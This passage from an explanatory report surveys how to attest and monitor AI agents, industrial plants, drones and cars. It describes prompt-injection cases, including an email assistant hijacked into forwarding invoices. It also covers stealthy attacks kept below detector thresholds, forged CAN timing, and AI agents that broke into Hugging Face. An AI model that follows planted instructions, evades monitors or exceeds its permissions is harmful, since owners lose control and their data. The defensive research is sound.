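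- An Agent Card, part of Google's Agent2Agent protocol, is a file that lists an agent's abilities and login requirements for other agents to read, as Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, explain.
- A decentralised identifier, which Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe, lets an agent prove its identity cryptographically without a central registry.
- An Agent Identity Document lists an agent's configuration and the type of proof required for each part of it.

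*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the company hosting the agent may be dishonest. Such a host could swap the model, or invent an answer and attribute it to the agent. One remedy the paper proposes is a notarised record of the encrypted connection to the model's provider, which shows that a given reply came from that provider. These proofs typically made calls take up to three times as long, and they don't prevent the host from delaying or withholding an output.

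An identifier also can't guarantee good behaviour because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same model can respond differently to the same input. Expiring credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen identity, but they don't address planted instructions, which an agent carries out under its own identity.

### What researchers have measured in AI agents

Three further systems apply attestation to AI agents, alongside AEGIS. They differ mainly in what they measure.

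| System | What it checks | Main test result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Underlying platform, model, agent code, policies, inputs and results | Policies cut the success of five kinds of attack from 90–100% to 0% | 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 the model, 1.6 the agent |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A safety filter and the program that runs it | Verification exposed all 210 simulated alterations | Responses and filter checks 25–38% slower; server 18.5 times the hourly price |
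| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Model, approved tools and standing instructions | With its other controls, raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% | About 174 microseconds per request |
| AEGIS | Files, connections and programs the agent uses, against its authorised job | Detected four kinds of attack in every trial | About half a second to detect an attack at the default setting |

Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the cloud company's software. The hardware measures the program when it loads and signs the result.

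*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system whose attestation report is designed to cover everything that shapes an agent's output, including the model and any add-ons to it, the agent's code and the graphics processor that runs the model. A full attestation takes about 25 seconds, which is too long to repeat before every action, so Omega stores the measurements of parts that rarely change. It then measures only the new input and result, which adds about 200 milliseconds. Bodea and colleagues verified the attestation protocol with an automated prover. The evidence for the complete system is weaker, because their prototype lacked the hardware-enforced barrier that the design puts between the agents and the software supervising them, and they evaluated it without the trusted start-up sequence.

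*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of how customers can confirm that a company checks its agent's answers with the safety filter, or guardrail, it promised. In the paper's system, the protected hardware measures the filter and the program around it, then signs a report that covers the customer's request and the agent's response. Producing the report takes about a tenth of a second, and checking it takes 5 milliseconds. The hardware does not measure the agent, which loads afterwards, so the company can keep it secret. An owner who rents an agent could use such a report to confirm that the host had not switched off the filter, but not which agent was running.

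The Agent Trust Infrastructure is for organisations whose agents send each other requests. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested it with 14 kinds of attack and agents built on five models. They added one layer of defence at a time to separate the effects of identity checks and attestation. When an attacker secretly replaced the agent's model, identity checks stopped none of the attempts, because the agent's key and certificate had not changed. Attestation stopped all of them, and it raised the share of blocked attempts to rewrite the agent's standing instructions from 27% to 100%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before.

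Those results come from a simulation that ran all the organisations inside one program and used simple comparisons instead of signed hardware reports. In the version that Nguyen and Husain released for general use, the computer hosting the agent produces the report, so an attacker who controls that computer can report the approved model while running another.

Hardware attestation is meant to let an owner verify what software an agent is running, but the owner then has to trust the hardware. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from trusted hardware more than once. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report about what software is running, and the verifier will accept it until someone revokes the key. Omega's design explicitly excludes physical attacks, which matters for unattended machines because a drone may spend hours where strangers can reach it. Keys that even the owner can't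 extract are harder to steal, but people disagree about whether owners should accept hardware they can't override.

### Prompt injection passes the check

The most serious objection to attesting AI agents is that prompt injection changes nothing that attestation usually measures. If a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction, the agent that reads it still has the approved model, tools and standing instructions. The hidden text is only an input, so every hash still matches when the agent follows it and pays a criminal.

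Nguyen and Husain's experiment directly tests this objection. Without any defences, the agents resisted 51% of prompt injections. With identity checks, attestation and the rest of the blocking defences switched on, they resisted 52%, a difference far smaller than the experiment's random variation. The resistance came from the models, and ranged from none in two models to 93% in another. Nguyen and Husain had not designed their system to stop prompt injection, so these results don't show that it failed at its intended purpose. But an owner can't treat a successful attestation as evidence that nobody has redirected the agent.

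Control-flow attestation seems unlikely to help. C-FLAT does not cover attacks that change only a program's data, and prompt injection is an attack of that kind. The software that runs a language model performs much the same operations whether it processes a legitimate invoice or a malicious one.

AEGIS responds to the objection by changing what it attests. Li and colleagues give each agent a profile of what its authorised job requires: which files it may read, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent actually does. Every second it signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a verifier, which compares them with the profile. The verifier doesn't need to recognise the malicious instruction, only an action outside the job. Depending on how serious the violation is, the system can slow the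 agent down, cut off its access to shared storage, suspend it or terminate it. (This is close to detecting hijacking from an agent's trace, but the standard of comparison is a declared job rather than a learned pattern.)

Li and colleagues tested four ways of planting instructions or smuggling out data: through shared research files, through temporary storage shared with another user's job, through a compromised tool, and through two agents working together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. By then, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes in the median trial, which is little data but could be enough for a password. In deliberately extreme tests, AEGIS slowed opening files by 24% and reading them by 28%, but it slowed most simulated workloads by less than 5%.

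In a controlled version of the tests, the job profile was not enough to catch all four attacks. AEGIS caught three without its list of known malicious instructions, but needed the list to catch the compromised tool. A profile that specified only file locations caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, but that is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several per cent, which would mean many false alarms a night for an agent that performs thousands of actions.

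Another approach is to accept that an attacker may redirect the model, and to attest a separate program that limits what the model can do. Omega's policies work this way. Bodea and colleagues tested them against planted instructions that told an agent to leak data, read forbidden files or repeat a purchase. The policies blocked every attempt, and each check took about 40 milliseconds. However, the researchers wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, whereas an owner would have to anticipate them. The attacks also still disrupted the agents' work. One model made the correct tool call in 99% of normal tasks, but in only 71% under attack without the policies and 81% with them.

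The money-transfer test most resembles the invoice agent's situation. The planted instruction was to increase the amount of a payment that the user had requested. Omega blocked the increase by asking the user to confirm the transfer. A sleeping owner can't confirm anything, so the agent must either wait until morning or pay without confirmation.

Attesting that a safety filter ran does not make the filter accurate. The content filter in Jin and colleagues' tests caught only 54% of unsafe material. They warn companies not to advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety, especially since a dishonest developer can study the open-source filter and learn to bypass it.

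Checking an agent's actions can catch misbehaviour that checking its software would miss, even when prompt injection is not the cause. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would presumably have passed a software attestation, because nobody had tampered with them. A profile that forbade connections to outside companies could have flagged them whatever the cause of their behaviour. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as its profiles, and that an action the profile permits is not a violation. If the invoice agent may pay any approved supplier up to £10,000, a planted instruction to pay one of them £9,000 for nothing will pass.

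## Watching how vehicles, drones and plants behave

A system like AEGIS checks an AI agent's behavior against a job profile that somebody has to write. For a pump or a drone, physics already provides a stricter profile. If a controller opens the inlet valve of a water tank, the level should rise at a speed that depends on the flow and the size of the tank. If the level sensor reports something else, either a part has failed or somebody is interfering.

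Most detectors for plants and drones, and some for cars, use a model of the machine to predict the next sensor reading from earlier readings and the commands the machine received. The difference between the prediction and the real reading is called the residual. It is almost never zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so the detector raises an alarm only when the residual is very large or stays large. Unlike attestation, this method can detect a false sensor signal that reaches a machine whose software is genuine.

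### From a residual to an alarm

The model can be very simple. For a water tank, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, needed only the fact that water does not appear or vanish. Over one second:

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the base

If 2 litres a second flow into a tank with a base of 2 square metres, and nothing flows out, the level should rise by 1 millimetre a second. If the level is 500 mm now, the model predicts 501 mm a second later. If the sensor then reads 504 mm, the residual is 3 mm. For more complicated machines, engineers usually fit a model to recordings of normal operation.

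The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold. Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed worked this way. Such a test has no memory, so an error just below the threshold can continue for a week without an alarm. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. In the version that Urbina and colleagues used:

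S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

Here r(k) is the residual at reading k, and b is an allowance slightly larger than a typical normal residual. S therefore keeps falling back to zero in normal operation. When residuals stay above b, S grows, and the detector raises an alarm once S exceeds a threshold. It then resets S to zero.

Suppose b is 2 mm. At reading 4 a wave hits the sensor. From reading 7 on, an intruder falsifies the level slightly, which makes every residual 4 mm.

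| Reading | Residual (mm) | S | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Normal |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Normal |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Normal |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | Wave |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Normal |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Normal |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | False readings begin |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | False readings |
| 9 | 4 | 7 | False readings |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | False readings |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm sounds at reading 8, the second false one. With a threshold of 8, it sounds at reading 10, the fourth. The higher threshold costs two readings of delay, but two waves in a row would have raised S to 6 and set off a false alarm at the lower one. A threshold of 1 would have caught the very first false reading, after a false alarm for the single wave. (The table shows S without the resets.)

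A test without memory does badly on the same data, because any threshold high enough to keep the wave, at 5 mm, from triggering an alarm also misses the intruder, at 4 mm, however long the attack lasts.

The size of the falsification matters too. Residuals of 2.5 mm would add only half a millimetre to S per reading, so the detector with a threshold of 8 would need 17 readings, starting from zero, to raise an alarm. Residuals of 2 mm would never trigger it.

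### How good the trade can get

Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, worked out in 1971 how short the delay can be for a given rate of false alarms. Let T be the reading at which the alarm sounds. E∞[T] is the average time to a false alarm if no takeover ever happens. D(T) is the average delay after a takeover, in the worst case over when the takeover begins and what the readings before it looked like. Lorden's problem was to

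minimise D(T) subject to E∞[T] ≥ γ

where γ is the shortest average time between false alarms that the owner will accept. Lorden proved that the cumulative-sum test solves this problem as γ becomes very large, and that the smallest possible delay is then roughly

D ≈ ln(γ) / I

where I measures how much evidence of the change each reading carries on average. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem. In 1986 George Moustakides showed that the test is exactly optimal, and not only in the limit, as *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) recounts.

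Owners can make false alarms much rarer without adding much delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. For a sensor that reports once a second, one false alarm a day means a γ of 86,400 readings, whose logarithm is about 11.4. One false alarm every hundred days gives a logarithm of about 16, so the delay grows by only about 40%. The delay also depends on I, which shrinks when the falsification is smaller. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, an intruder who halves the size of the falsification makes the delay about four times as long.

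Real plants don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the owner knows the statistics of the readings both before and after the takeover, but nobody knows in advance what an intruder's readings will look like. The optimal test adds up a likelihood ratio computed from both sets of statistics, whereas the practical version uses |r| − b. Lorden's measure of delay is also pessimistic, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out, because it assumes the least helpful readings before the change. The result is therefore best read as a guide to how detection delay trades off against false alarms, and an owner still has to measure the delay on the actual machine.

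### Plants: how much harm fits below the threshold

Researchers usually score a detector by its recall and its false-positive rate. Urbina and colleagues argue that recall is a poor measure against an intruder who knows the detector and adapts to it. They assume this intruder always keeps the alarm statistic just below the threshold, so every detector has zero recall. Staying below the threshold still limits what the intruder can do, so they measure how far an undetected attack can push the process per minute, along with the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one is the one that lets an undetected attack do less harm.

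They also prefer the time between false alarms to the false-positive rate, because the rate doesn't show how often the detector makes a decision. At one decision a second, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

Most of their physical experiments used a room-sized plant in Singapore that purifies water in six stages. One stage adds acid to control the water's pH, and water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. The first attacks they tried were easy to detect, and the cumulative-sum test caught them all, including one on the acid pump that the test without memory missed. An ordinary evaluation would have included only these attacks, giving a recall of 100%.

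They then tried attacks designed to stay hidden. Such an attack could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when the detector used a fairly simple linear model, but needed more than five minutes when it used the most detailed non-linear model. No model kept the pH above 5 indefinitely.

The results for a tank elsewhere in the plant were better. The controller shuts the inlet when the sensor reports a set level, and the tank overflows if the true level rises 0.3 m above that. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, the test without memory allowed a large spill unless its threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented any spill with a threshold that produced a false alarm about every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, and it may be with an operator in the room, but at night one tank would produce three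 or four false alarms. The estimate of the false-alarm rate also comes from only eight hours of normal operation.

Urbina and colleagues studied network traffic from a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers. They found that an intruder had less room to manipulate a signal undetected when the model predicted it with the help of another, closely related signal than when it modelled the signal alone. This assumes that the intruder controls only one of the two. In simulations of a power grid, an ordinary controller that keeps correcting for accumulated error gradually cancelled the effect of a hijacked actuator, until only attacks with no effect could stay hidden. The controller did not protect against falsified sensors in this way.

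### Adding a signal to expose replayed readings

If an intruder shows the operators readings recorded during normal operation, as Stuxnet did, the residuals can soon return to their usual size. A better model or a lower threshold won't help much then, because the replayed readings look normal.

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, for example by opening a valve slightly more or less than it otherwise would. The real process responds to this signal, so genuine readings contain a faint trace of it. The detector also receives the signal and uses it to predict the readings. Replayed readings contain a trace of the signal from when they were recorded instead of the current one, so the residuals are larger than normal.

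Adding the watermark signal means deliberately controlling the process a little worse. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of signal as an optimisation problem that balances detection against control performance. Control engineers usually measure performance by combining how far the process strays from its target with how much control effort it takes to keep it there.

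A watermark can make control substantially worse. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) simulates a watermark strong enough to raise the control cost, the penalty the controller tries to minimize, by 40%. The simulation ran 1,000 times for 200 steps each. Without the watermark, the evidence of a replay faded to zero, but with it the evidence stayed above a minimum level that rises in proportion to the watermark's strength. The 40% increase was chosen for the experiment, and a plant could use a weaker watermark but would wait longer for an alarm. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) extends the method to machines that move continuously but have digital controllers, using a quadrotor drone as its example.

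Watermarking also depends on keeping the random signal secret. An intruder who can rewrite the controller, as Stuxnet did, could probably read a watermark generated inside it.

### What the scores on a water-treatment plant are worth

The Singapore plant, SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), has also supplied the most widely used data for testing industrial detectors. Its operators ran it normally for seven days and under attack for four, and recorded data from 51 sensors and actuators. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on plant controllers, reports 495,000 samples for training and 449,919 for testing. About 12% of the test samples fall within an attack, a higher share than at most real plants.

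Many published scores on this data depend on point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. One attack in the SWaT recording lasts about ten hours. A detector that raised its first alarm in the final minute would get credit for all ten hours, even though it took almost that long to detect the attack. Siwon Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that point adjustment can inflate results and distort comparisons between detectors. In 2023, Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh published a critique of the common benchmarks, which they described in the title as "creating the illusion of progress".

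Some newer work avoids the practice. *PhaseNet++* (2026), for example, reports unadjusted scores for its SWaT detector and describes the evaluation as conservative. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that the metric, the tuning and the evaluation protocol can also change the ranking of detectors substantially.

An even more basic problem is that normal operation changes. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) scored the residuals of five published detectors in the same way. On SWaT, they set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. At those thresholds, four of the five flagged between 78% and 80% of the normal moments in the later recording, too many false alarms for an owner to keep using them. The fifth, GeCo, which derives explicit models of the process, flagged 1.3%.

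The obvious remedy is to keep updating the detector's model of normal behavior. Shi and colleagues tried this on SWaT and two other industrial testbeds. They updated the detectors with the previous 12 hours of data and paused the updates when alarms became frequent. They then measured the probability that a detector scores a random moment during an attack higher than a random normal moment; guessing would give 0.5. The average over 15 combinations of detector and testbed was 0.751 with no updates and 0.759 with constant updates.

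Updating helped so little on average because it can train the detector to treat an attack as normal. GeCo, which already did well on SWaT without updating, fell from 0.887 to 0.518 with it. When Shi and colleagues updated only the combinations whose residuals had stayed far above normal for most of the recording, the average rose to 0.809. They chose those combinations using the whole recording, which an owner monitoring a live system can't do.

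Continually adjusting the alarm threshold was enough for one of the four failing detectors. The detector then caught 71% of attacked moments and flagged 3.3% of normal ones, down from 80%. That still adds up to about 48 minutes of false alarms a day.

### Drones: detection within a second

A drone carries several sensors that measure its motion in different ways, so it can check one against another. A satellite receiver gives its position, and a barometer gives an independent estimate of its height. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure its acceleration and rotation, which the autopilot can use to work out how the drone should have moved since the last satellite fix. If the satellite position shows a climb, as in the Texas test, but the other sensors register none, the disagreement is a residual. Common open-source autopilots already reject a satellite fix that differs too much from their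 prediction.

The check can miss a false signal that moves away from the true position slowly enough. Small errors in the accelerometers add up, so the position calculated from them drifts within minutes, and the autopilot has to tolerate some disagreement between that position and the signal.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, add a model of the whole vehicle. The vehicle's weight, shape and control software together determine how it responds when the autopilot commands, say, a 10-degree roll. Choi and colleagues call these regularities control invariants. To find them, they fly ordinary missions, record the autopilot's commands and the vehicle's responses, and fit equations to the recordings. Five missions were enough for reasonable accuracy on the drone whose results they show.

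They then insert a small program into the vehicle's control loop. On each pass, it predicts the vehicle's state, squares the difference between the prediction and the measurement, and averages the result over a window of half a second to 5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. If the average exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm. If the window ends without an alarm, the program clears the accumulated error, so that a gust of wind doesn't affect the checks for the rest of the flight. Within each window, the prediction runs independently of the sensors, because false readings could otherwise corrupt it.

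Choi and colleagues tried this on 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, some real and some simulated. It added less than 2.3% to the running time of the control software. In 20 normal missions per vehicle it raised no false alarms, and in 20 missions with attacks it detected every one, after 0.2 seconds on average. They reported detection times for five of their case studies on real vehicles:

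| Vehicle | What the attack changed | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | Readings of the motion sensors | 0.1 seconds |
| Quadrotor drone | Signal to one motor | 0.1 seconds |
| Quadrotor drone | A setting in the control software | 1.1 seconds |
| Ground rover | Signal to the steering | 0.1 seconds |
| Ground rover | Satellite position | 0.6 seconds |

The changed setting took longest to detect because its effects on the drone's flight built up gradually. In the first two cases, the detector raised its alarm within a tenth of a second, but nothing on board was set up to respond, and the drone crashed. Responding to alarms was outside the scope of Choi and colleagues' work.

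These times are much shorter than any in the record of real takeovers, where hours counted as fast, but they were measured under favourable conditions. The researchers simulated the attacks with code added to the vehicles' own software, and most of the attacks were abrupt. Errors stayed small in test winds below 25 metres a second, which is storm force, and rose significantly at 30. Choi and colleagues warn that conditions absent from the training flights may cause false alarms, and that a change of payload changes the model. A delivery drone's payload changes with every delivery. The researchers suggest preparing a separate model for each configuration.

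They also acknowledged that an intruder might escape notice by closely imitating the vehicle's normal behaviour, though they expected this to be difficult. Two years later Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020), in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, tested detectors of this type against attacks designed to stay below the detection threshold. The detectors missed the attacks, which could push a vehicle far off its target or make it crash, so an undetected attack can destroy a drone.

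### Cars: recognising a controller by its clock

Inside a car, a detector usually watches messages on the CAN bus, where any controller can send a message under another's identifier. Most of these messages are periodic. The wheel-speed message, for example, might arrive every 20 milliseconds. If a hijacked controller adds false wheel speeds, the messages arrive too often, and if somebody silences the real sender, they stop. A detector that only counts messages can catch both, but it can't catch a hijacked controller that sends a silenced controller's messages at the usual rate. According to *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Cho and Shin, 2016), the researchers who took over a Jeep in 2015 needed this kind of impersonation to control its brakes.

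Cho and Shin's detector identifies the sender of a message by its clock. Each controller keeps time with its own quartz crystal, and no two crystals run at exactly the same speed. A controller's clock can drift by as much as 2.4 seconds a day. The detector records when each periodic message arrives and keeps a running total of the deviations from schedule. Plotted against time, the total forms a nearly straight line whose slope shows how fast or slow the sender's clock runs.

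In a 2013 Honda Accord, two messages from one controller both drifted from their schedule by 78 microseconds per second, and two from another drifted by 200. If a message's drift rate suddenly changes, a different controller is probably sending it. The detector uses the old rate to predict the next deviation and applies a cumulative-sum test to the prediction error. It can also compare the new rate with those of the other controllers to identify the likely sender, which few other methods can do.

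Two controllers can have similar fingerprints. In data from a 2010 Toyota Camry, the slopes of two controllers differed by only 3%. Cho and Shin could still separate them, because short-term fluctuations in timing match closely between messages from the same controller and hardly at all between messages from different ones. The method doesn't work for messages sent at irregular times, but only 3 of 42 messages in the Camry and none of 55 in a Dodge pickup were irregular.

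The detector caught all three types of attack in a laboratory network and in the Honda, with a false-positive rate of 0.055%. For a message that arrives every 20 milliseconds, it makes a new estimate every 0.4 seconds, or 216,000 in a day of continuous driving. If the false-positive rate applies to each estimate, monitoring that message alone would produce more than 100 false alarms a day.

Later tests also undermined the idea that a clock can't be forged. *Shape of the Cloak* (2018) showed on a laboratory network and on a real car that an intruder can imitate another controller's timing well enough to evade this detector and a variant of it. The clock's speed is a physical property of the crystal, but the detector measures only when messages arrive, and software controls that timing.

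*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. It tested five other detectors on seven public datasets, training them only on normal traffic. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three of these detectors on six of the recordings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks a detector flags and the share of normal traffic it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 50%.

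| Recording | Order of messages | Statistics of message traffic | Relationships between messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo V40 (DAGA) | 99.8% | 56.6% | 67.6% |
| Kia Soul (OTIDS) | 50.0% | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| Hyundai Sonata (Car-Hacking) | 82.8% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Opel Astra | 80.0% | 82.8% | 50.0% |
| Renault Clio | 71.0% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Car on a test stand (ROAD) | 55.6% | 96.5% | 57.8% |

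No detector was best on every dataset. Each did well on the data its inventors used and often much worse on other data. The detector based on message order was almost perfect on the Volvo but no better than chance on the Kia. The Opel and Renault recordings come from the same research group and contain the same types of attack, yet the third detector scored 50% on one and 90% on the other. Two detectors that model the signals inside the messages scored about 91% on synthetic data but only 59% to 76% on two sets of recordings from real cars.

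Koltai and colleagues mostly kept the default settings, so careful tuning for each car might raise some of these numbers, but they argue that a detector that needs manual tuning for every new car would be hard to deploy. They had planned to include a sixth method, but found that the widely cited paper presenting it had apparently swapped the counts of correctly flagged attacks and correctly ignored normal messages. The method's inventors confirmed the inconsistency.

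Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer that wants approval for a new type of car must show that it has processes to monitor for attacks, detect them and respond. The monitoring must be continual, cover cars already on the road, and include the ability to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. The manufacturer must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't prescribe a detector or set a maximum detection time, and the duty falls on the manufacturer. A car could therefore comply even if its owner learns of an attack only when the manufacturer chooses to tell them.

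### Physically ordinary commands

To avoid an alarm, an intruder has to keep the machine's behavior close to what a model of its physics predicts, which slows the harm or limits its size. In the water plant, a better model roughly doubled the time a hidden attack needed to make the water dangerously acidic, but the extra minutes are useful only if something can respond within them.

The protection disappears if the intruder controls every sensor and every actuator. Urbina and colleagues note that such an intruder can report the readings the model expects while driving the plant into any state. The residual then stays near zero. A sensor on a separate connection that the intruder has not reached would restore some protection.

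An easier way to defeat these detectors is to give the machine a normal command. The models predict how a machine will respond to the commands it receives, whoever sent them. If a thief with the owner's credentials sends a drone to a different field, the drone turns, climbs and lands just as the model predicts. If an intruder at a plant raises the set level of a tank from 0.6 to 0.7 metres, the valves open and the water rises at the correct speed. Choi and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't know the mission will behave in ways that reveal the attack. That is plausible for someone interfering with a sensor from outside, but it doesn't apply to someone who can rewrite the mission. To catch that attacker, the owner has to compare the new destination with a flight plan stored where the attacker can't edit it.

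## Watching what an AI agent does

A planted instruction does little harm until an AI agent acts on it. To steal a file or move money, the agent has to call a tool, and software outside the model can record every call. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) treats that record as a natural place to look for evidence of a hijacking. The record won't help much with an agent that only gives advice. For example, a recruiter's system that recommends a candidate because of hidden text in a CV may make no unusual tool call.

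An agent's trace lists, for each step, the name of the tool, the arguments the agent passed to it (such as a recipient's address) and the result. Many logs also include the reasoning the model wrote before the call. Researchers have paid much more attention to what agents take in than to what they do. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 66% dealt mainly with weaknesses in how agents take in material and 4.7% with weaknesses in how they act.

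### One request, two traces

Suppose an architect, Maria, asks her email assistant to find the surveyor's report that arrived today and forward it to her colleague Tom. She then goes home.

| Step | Normal run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search inbox for "surveyor": one message | Search inbox for "surveyor": one message |
| 2 | Read the message: report attached | Read the message: report attached, with a planted instruction to send recent invoices to an outside "audit" address |
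| 3 | Look up Tom: address found | Search inbox for "invoice": 12 messages |
| 4 | Forward the report to Tom: sent | Forward the 12 messages to the outside address: sent |
| 5 | | Look up Tom: address found |
| 6 | | Forward the report to Tom: sent |

Maria allows her assistant to search and forward mail, so every call in the hijacked run is permitted. Tom also gets his report, and nothing looks wrong in the morning. The signs of the hijacking are the order of the calls, the outside address, and the fact that nobody asked for invoices.

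The assistant might also have read the planted instruction and ignored it. The trace would then contain the same malicious text at step 2, followed by the normal steps 3 and 4. A detector that reacts to the text alone would falsely report a hijacking.

### Where researchers get hijacked traces

Owners rarely have a collection of real hijackings to test a detector on, so researchers simulate them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. They include 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals in total. Pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the total at over 900.

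To check whether an attack succeeded, AgentDojo runs ordinary code that inspects the environment afterwards, for instance to see whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo measures how often attacks succeed and doesn't label individual steps. Abbasi and colleagues turned its recorded runs of five models into a test for detectors. They counted the 392 runs with no attack as benign and the 2,294 runs in which the attacker reached the goal as hijacked. They separately scored another 4,987 runs in which the attack failed. The mailboxes and bank accounts were invented, but real models chose the actions. One model, GPT-4o, produced 81% of the hijacked runs.

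*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) is larger and entirely synthetic. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote its 12,536 traces for email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. The model wrote each trace in one go, including the tools' results, so no agent was running. Each of the 71,024 steps has one of four labels: benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. The steps in Maria's hijacked trace would be labelled benign, injection point, hijacked, hijacked, benign, benign.

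The traces fall into four groups:

- 4,000 are normal runs.
- 5,536 are hijackings. In 3,136 of them, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In 1,500 the agent obeys for one or two steps and then recovers, and in 900 it carries on normally for a while before taking a single harmful step.
- 1,500 are failed attacks, in which the agent reads the planted instruction and refuses.
- 1,500 are harmless runs that look suspicious. In one, a user wants an email thread summarised for two colleagues. The thread mentions forwarding a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 transfer. But the audit address belongs to the user's own company, and the assistant does only what the user asked.

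The labels come from the instructions given to the model that wrote the traces. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked more than 1,200 traces by hand and estimate that 99.6% of the labels are correct. They also had a language model screen the traces, and it mistook harmless look-alikes for harmful traces.

### Rules learned from normal runs

TraceAegis learns what an agent normally does and flags departures from it. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a clinic assistant that sends patients to the right department. The assistant records the symptoms, then analyses them, and only then calls a department's tool.

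TraceAegis uses logs of normal runs to work out which tools come before which others. Some patients need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the assistant may call these tools in either order, so TraceAegis puts them on the same level. It then cuts each run into short chains, such as record, analyse, orthopaedics, and a language model summarises when each chain occurs. If knee pain and arm pain have both led to orthopaedics, the resulting rule allows either.

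TraceAegis checks a new run in two stages. It first looks for chains that never occurred in the normal runs, such as one that calls a department before recording any symptoms. If the order is familiar, it checks the conditions. A run in which the assistant sends a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat would fail this second check.

In Maria's hijacked run, the assistant forwards mail without first looking up the recipient. If it had always looked up recipients before forwarding, the order of its actions would be enough to reveal the hijacking. If Maria often has it forward messages to outside accountants, the order may be familiar, and detection would depend on the conditions.

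Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic assistant and on an agent that handles purchase requests. Using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis flagged 289 of 300 abnormal clinic runs and 280 of 300 abnormal purchasing runs. The published precision implies about 10 false alarms among 300 normal clinic runs and 21 among 300 normal purchasing runs. Without the learned rules, DeepSeek-V3 caught only 233 of the abnormal clinic runs and 227 of the abnormal purchasing runs. Half of the abnormal runs came from slightly altering normal tasks or tool results, so these scores don't measure hijacking detection alone.

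TraceAegis was also tested at a technology company whose own staff attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. It flagged 132 of the 140 runs in which the sequence of steps had been manipulated. In one run, a payload hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before the final check instead of after it, although no single step contained suspicious text.

The normal runs that TraceAegis learns from must not include any hijacked ones. New runs can add relationships to its model of the agent but never remove any, so if a hijacked run were included, TraceAegis would presumably accept that run's sequence of calls from then on.

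### Counting tools and following their order

Detectors that need less computation ignore most of the text. Abbasi and colleagues tested one that counts how often the agent called each tool and takes ten other measurements, including the number of steps, the variety of tools, the share of calls that change something and the length of the results. A logistic regression weights these numbers, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the agent has been hijacked.

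Maria's two runs differ only slightly on such measures. The hijacked run has six steps, two of which send something, while the other has four steps, one of which sends something. Two innocent requests on the same evening could produce the same numbers.

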